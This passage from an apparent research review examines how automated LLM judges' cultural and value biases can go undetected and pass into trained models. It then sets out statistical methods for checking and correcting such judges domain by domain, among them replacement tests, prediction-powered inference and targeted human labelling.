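Researchers have thus tested judges' value biases much more thoroughly than whether those biases pass to the models trained on their verdicts. None of these studies measures how far a judge differs from people on hierarchy, individualism or harm, then trains a model on that judge's verdicts and asks people whether the model has shifted in the same direction. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) has a suitable design because it trains models on judges with a bias of known type and size, but its tasks are sentiment, summaries and dialogue.

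### How a tilt can go unnoticed

The agreement rate would not necessarily reveal the judge's preference in the amplification example. Suppose people are evenly split between the two answers. A judge that picks the individualist answer 60% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen person 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. A judge with no preference would also score 50%, and so would one that always picked the individualist answer.

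Deliberately biased judges can also look about as reliable as people. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* reports that such judges agreed with human labels on 63% of summaries and 67% of dialogues. Xiao and colleagues cite two early feedback projects in which trained raters agreed with one another or with the researchers in 77% and 63% of cases. The tasks differ, but a developer who saw a judge reach 67% might reasonably attribute the remaining disagreement to ordinary variation.

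Developers also tend to check overall quality rather than particular values. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained the same model with three different judges and found similar quality on difficult questions, creative writing and legal tasks. This helps developers choose a cheaper judge, but two models could get the same quality score while giving opposite advice about leaving home against a parent's wishes.

The model that grades the final test may share the training judge's biases. *QUBRIC* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its grader, and in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, one of the training judges and the final grader both came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. If the training judge and the final grader both prefer individualist answers, training will appear to have improved the model.

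Using several judges helps only with errors they do not share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines judges to produce a more reliable reward, but warns that the trained models still inherit biases the judges share. It also discards the answers on which judges disagree most, and acknowledges that this could remove cases where one judge correctly spots a danger that the others miss. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have spotted dangers in regulated advice that the other judges missed.

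Some values are hard to notice because they appear in rubrics as matters of quality. Oh and colleagues point out that ideas of natural, engaging or well-structured writing vary between cultures. Western readers, for instance, often prefer a more concise and direct style than some East Asian readers do. Using a rubric that rewards "clear structure" could therefore train a model to avoid a style that its readers prefer, without anyone making a decision about culture.

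### One standard or several?

Replacing automated judges with people would not remove these problems. Human raters also have particular views, and Agarwal and colleagues note that preference data have come disproportionately from Western, English-speaking people. Even PRISM drew more than 40% of its participants from the United States and Britain. People also use rating scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of the scale while Americans readily gave high scores. If a developer pools the scores without adjustment, the Americans' stronger ratings could count for more.

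Users can read written principles and object to them, as they can with prescriptive guidelines for human raters. But a principle such as "choose the more respectful answer" leaves the judge to interpret "respectful", and users cannot inspect that interpretation. A more specific principle, such as "do not advise users to contradict a manager in front of others", moves the decision about what counts as respectful from the judge to the people who write the principles, who can then defend or change it.

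The public can also help write the principles a judge applies. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. These have a better claim to represent the public than a company's own list, but only the American public. Voting on principles also doesn't settle how a judge will apply them.

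The case for a single standard is strongest for serious harm. Instructions for poisoning someone are dangerous wherever the user lives, and many people believe that protection from violence should not depend on local opinion. A common standard can also protect minorities whose neighbours disapprove of them. Oh and colleagues want evaluation to take culture seriously, but they say this does not mean accepting every cultural norm uncritically.

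Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, argue against a single standard for cultural work such as letters, stories and conversation. Several interpretations of the same text can be valid, and what looks like bias to one group may be what gives the text its value for another. Their argument is convincing for a condolence letter, where no fact makes reserve worse than warmth. It is weaker where a wrong answer could injure someone. Questions such as what counts as hate speech fall between these cases, and Oh and colleagues report significant disagreement on that question even between English-speaking countries. A platform still needs one rule for each such decision, but it doesn't have to use the same rule everywhere.

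Giving each country its own standard would still fail to represent many people, since most of the variation in work values lies within countries. If 60% of a country favours obeying one's parents, training could also amplify that majority so that the other 40% hardly ever receive the advice they prefer.

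## How can a judge be checked and corrected domain by domain?

Suppose a developer wants one automated judge to grade the advice a chatbot gives users in Nigeria and Germany for harm, politeness and respect for rank. The developer needs to know whether the judge can replace human raters in each domain. Where it can't, the developer has to decide whether to correct its scores or go back to human raters.

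### Planning the comparison

The developer should write down the domains, and which items belong to each, before anyone sees the judge's scores. Otherwise it is easy to redraw the domains until the judge looks good in all of them. The final check also has to use items that are new to the judge, because agreement on items used to tune its prompt, as in Pluralis, would overstate how well it matches human raters.

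The raters should come from the groups whose standards the judge is supposed to apply, and they should get the same instructions as the judge. At least three raters from each group should label every item. The developer can then report, for each domain and group, how often the judge agrees with a rater and how often two raters from that group agree with each other.

A multilevel model can test whether the judge does worse in one domain after allowing for how much people disagree there. Each row of data compares one person's label with another label for the same item, which comes either from the judge or from a second person in the same group. For harm and respect, the model is:

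log-odds of a match = β₀ + β₁ judge + β₂ respect + β₃ (judge × respect) + item + rater

- "Judge" is 1 if the other label comes from the judge and 0 if it comes from a person.
- "Respect" is 1 for items about respect and 0 for items about harm.
- The item and rater terms allow for texts that are hard for everyone and for people who often differ from others.
- β₃ measures whether the judge falls further short of people on respect than on harm.

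Suppose the judge matches people on 85% of harm items and 70% of respect items, while two people match each other on 87% and 72%. The judge trails human agreement by two points in both domains, so β₃ is close to zero, even though the judge's raw agreement is 15 points lower on respect. Adding terms for the raters' group would show whether this holds for both Nigerians and Germans.

### How many items does this take?

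The usual formula for the number of items per domain is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the agreement rates in the two domains. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the study would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For rates of 85% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or about 118 items per domain.

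| What the study should detect | Items per domain |
|---|---|
| 85% against 70% | 118 |
| The same gap, allowing for all ten comparisons among five domains | 200 |
| 85% against 80% | 903 |
| A drop from 85% to 70% in one group of raters but not in another | about 207 for each group |

Both groups can label the same items, but every extra group needs its own raters, so the cost grows with the number of groups.

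These figures assume one human label per item. Extra labels for the same item add less information than labels for new items, because a judge that misreads a text will usually disagree with most of the people who rated it. If the judge's matches with different raters of an item correlate at 0.4, five labels give about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, by the same formula as for panels of judges. With five labels per item, the developer would need about 62 items and 310 labels, instead of 118 items with one label each. The extra labels are still worth collecting because they are needed to measure how well people agree with each other.

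### The alternative annotator test

Agreement rates alone don't show whether a judge is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test for this. It requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters chose the judge's label, and what share chose the left-out rater's label.
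2. Count how often the judge did at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the rater's result, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than the rater's reduced result.
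5. Repeat this for every rater, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the judge does better than a rater on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge scores 0.80, the share of items on which it does at least as well as the rater, and the rater scores 0.85 by the same measure. The margin for experts is 0.20, so the judge has to beat 0.65, and its score is significantly higher. The margin for crowdworkers is 0.10, so it has to beat 0.75, and its score is not significantly higher. A judge can therefore count as beating a rater who did slightly better. Because the outcome depends on the margin, the developer should choose it before seeing the results.

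When a judge is used in several domains, Calderon and colleagues recommend running the test separately in each and correcting for multiple comparisons across all of them. Five domains with three raters each make 15 comparisons. The developer would then report that the judge passes in, say, three of five domains.

Their results on one dataset show why this matters. Experts rated replies to questions from queer teenagers on ten criteria. All six models, which date from 2024, passed on sensitivity. Only one or two passed on each of five other criteria, and none passed on the remaining four. The models often failed on criteria that called for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

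One weakness of the test for questions of value is that a judge can pass by always choosing the same label if that label is very common. In SummEval, 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency were 5, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels.

The test's other weakness is that it rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the test is used on labels, no judge can do better than one that always gives the majority answer. They suggest giving more weight to raters from minorities, or to items that a single rater flags, but the developer then has to decide how much weight to add.

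### Swapping one person for a judge

The alternative annotator test needs raters who have each labelled many of the same items, and crowdworkers often label only a few. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues, who include the authors of the earlier test, published AltRA-Test to remove this requirement. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each.
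2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the judge's and calculate alpha again.
4. Add a margin to the new alpha, equal to a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the new alpha plus the margin exceeds the human alpha in at least 95% of the samples.

If human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so alpha may fall to just above 0.34 when the judge replaces a person.

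The margin grows as people agree less, which makes the test unreliable when they hardly agree at all. Suppose a judge picks labels at random but uses each one as often as people do. Only one of the three pairs of labels for each item then comes from two people, so adding the judge cuts alpha to a third. If human alpha was 0.15, it falls by 0.10, which is more than the margin of 0.085, and the judge fails. If human alpha was 0.05, it falls by only 0.033, well within the margin of 0.095, so the same random judge passes.

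Simulations by Omar and colleagues show the same pattern. A random judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

They also simulated raters from two groups with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, even when it made somewhat more random errors than the raters did, but a judge that followed a heavily outnumbered smaller group rarely passed, even if it represented that group's views more accurately than the group's own members did. Passing therefore shows that a judge preserves what the panel agrees on overall, which may be mostly the larger group's view.

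Running the test within each group can reveal this problem. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, four judges passed the test against the whole panel. Of these, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra narrowly failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly failed in three groups.

Human alpha was below the advised minimum of 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, so passing in those groups means little. Latinx raters had the highest alpha, at 0.25, which left the judges the smallest margin and the most agreement to preserve. The judges' failures with that group might therefore reflect a stricter test as well as a poorer match.

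Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets, though not every judge could handle every kind of data. The judges passed in 35% of 201 judge-dataset pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Results depended more on the dataset than on the judge. On moral judgments of everyday conduct, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement (alpha) from 0.38 to 0.45. On the intensity of loneliness, the same replacement lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.57, and no judge passed.

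The two replacement tests can also give different results. Their results matched in 68 of the 94 cases where Omar and colleagues could run both. On a dataset about irony, nine judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test, while on DICES-350 four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older one. Nobody knows which results were right, because these datasets have no correct labels. In simulations, where the researchers knew the right answers, AltRA-Test accepted more of the good judges while accepting the same number of bad ones. A developer should still choose one test in advance rather than report whichever one the judge passes.

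Even a judge that raises agreement can be a problem when the variety of people's answers matters, as in a study of how opinions differ. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which a judge also fails if it raises alpha by more than the margin. This version needs many more items. With 300, a simulated judge exactly as accurate as the human raters passed only about half the time.

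### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that fails a replacement test can still help to estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people would accept. The judge labels all the replies, people label a small random sample, and the developer corrects the judge's average:

corrected average = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's label)

The last term comes only from the items that people labelled. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result is right on average, however biased the judge is, provided that the labelled items are a random sample. If people check only the replies on which the judge seemed unsure, the gap measured on those replies may not apply to the rest.

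The correction can be badly wrong when a developer combines domains. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of replies about harm and the same share about respect, while people accept 68% on harm and 48% on respect. The developer has the same number of human labels for each domain.

| | Harm | Respect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate | 70% | 70% |
| Human minus judge | −2 points | −22 points |
| After one pooled correction of −12 points | 58% | 58% |
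| After a separate correction for each domain | 68% | 48% |

The pooled correction gives the right average across the two domains, but it is wrong by ten points in each and hides the difference between them. On harm, the corrected score is less accurate than the judge's uncorrected score. The pooled correction also depends on the mix of items. If 90% of the human labels concerned harm, the correction would be −4 points, and both domains would have a corrected score of 66%.

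Correcting the judge separately in each domain requires enough human labels in every one, and it saves the fewest labels where the judge is worst. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 replies in each domain and people label 100. On harm, the judge wrongly accepts 4% of replies and wrongly rejects 2%. The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 4.9 points, compared with 9.1 points from the 100 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 350 human labels. On respect, the judge wrongly accepts 24% and wrongly rejects 2%, and the margin of error falls only from 9.8 to 9.1 points.

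Chen and colleagues also examine a version that gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict people's labels poorly. They compare both versions with an older method from medical testing. That method estimates how often the judge correctly identifies acceptable and unacceptable replies, then uses those rates to correct the share of replies it accepts. For yes-or-no labels, they prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the older method in large samples.

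*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts the judge's confidence in its choice between two answers, because correcting an average doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. For each group of comparisons, and at different levels of confidence, it measures the gap between the judge's confidence and the share of people who prefer the same answer. Suppose people prefer a certain kind of answer 75% of the time, while the judge is 90% confident in that answer in half of the cases and 60% confident in the other half. Its average confidence is right, but it is off by 15 points every time. The adjustment reduced known biases and improved the judge's performance on five datasets. Value domains could serve as the groups if each had enough human labels.

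### Spending human labels on the groups a judge gets wrong

Estimating a separate average for each group of raters requires even more labels, and a random sample may include few people from a small group. In March 2026, Mehrotra and colleagues introduced a method that is meant to use a limited number of labels where the judge is least accurate.

The researchers first collect human labels at random. They train a small model to predict the judge's error from a rater's gender, age, race and education, then collect more labels from the kinds of raters for whom it predicts large errors, updating the predictions after each batch. Finally, they correct the judge's average for each group. A label that had a 10% chance of selection counts four times as much as one that had a 40% chance, so the extra sampling doesn't distort the averages.

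In their main test, GPT-5.2 rated the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. The researchers could use only 200 of 1,000 human labels, and compared their method with the same correction based on a uniform random sample. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| | Uniform sample | Targeted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, raters over 50 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
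| Offensiveness, raters aged 18 to 34 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| Offensiveness, average of three age groups | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Politeness, raters over 50 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, average of three age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 |

Correction made a large difference. Without it, GPT-5.2's error on offensiveness for raters over 50 was 25 to 28 points, depending on the prompt. Telling the model to answer as a person with the rater's profile produced the largest error.

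The benefit of targeting was much smaller. On offensiveness, it reduced the error for the oldest raters by 0.4 points but raised it by 4.9 for the youngest, even though the youngest group lost only about two labels. The unequal weights probably made the estimates noisier. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help the hardest group rather than improve the average, but on offensiveness the gain for the oldest raters seems too small to justify the added error for the youngest.

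Targeting also can't help if the judge is about equally wrong for every group. The researchers found no significant differences between groups in the judge's error on datasets about irony and hate speech, so they did not run the method on them. They recommend checking for such differences in the first random sample. The method may also collect extra labels from a group whose members disagree with one another, because it cannot separate their disagreement from the judge's bias. A developer who already knows which groups matter could set a fixed number of labels for each. If 200 labels were split equally among three age groups, raters over 50 would provide about 67, compared with the 26 they provided under targeting.

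### When to withhold or divide a score

If people within the same group barely agree in a domain (alpha below 0.2), the developer should not publish a single score for that domain. A clearer rubric may help, as detailed guidelines did for Röttger and colleagues' raters. If it doesn't, the spread of people's answers is more informative than the judge's verdict.

If people agree within groups but not between them, each group should have its own score, because an average may not describe any of them. Where the chatbot needs one rule for everyone, someone should choose that rule openly rather than use the average by default.

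If people agree well with each other and the judge still fails, local raters should decide, though they don't always have to label everything. Suppose a judge matches people on 90% of the 7,000 replies where it is confident and 60% of the 3,000 where it is not. Sending those 3,000 to people would reduce mismatches from 1,900 to about 700. A classifier that flags contested items could also send them cases where the judge is confident but groups of people disagree.

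The developer also has to check the judge's confidence in each domain, since a judge may be confidently wrong about a custom it has never encountered. A random sample of the confident verdicts should therefore go to local raters. The final average must include the replies that people judged, because leaving them out would make a domain look better by removing its hardest cases.
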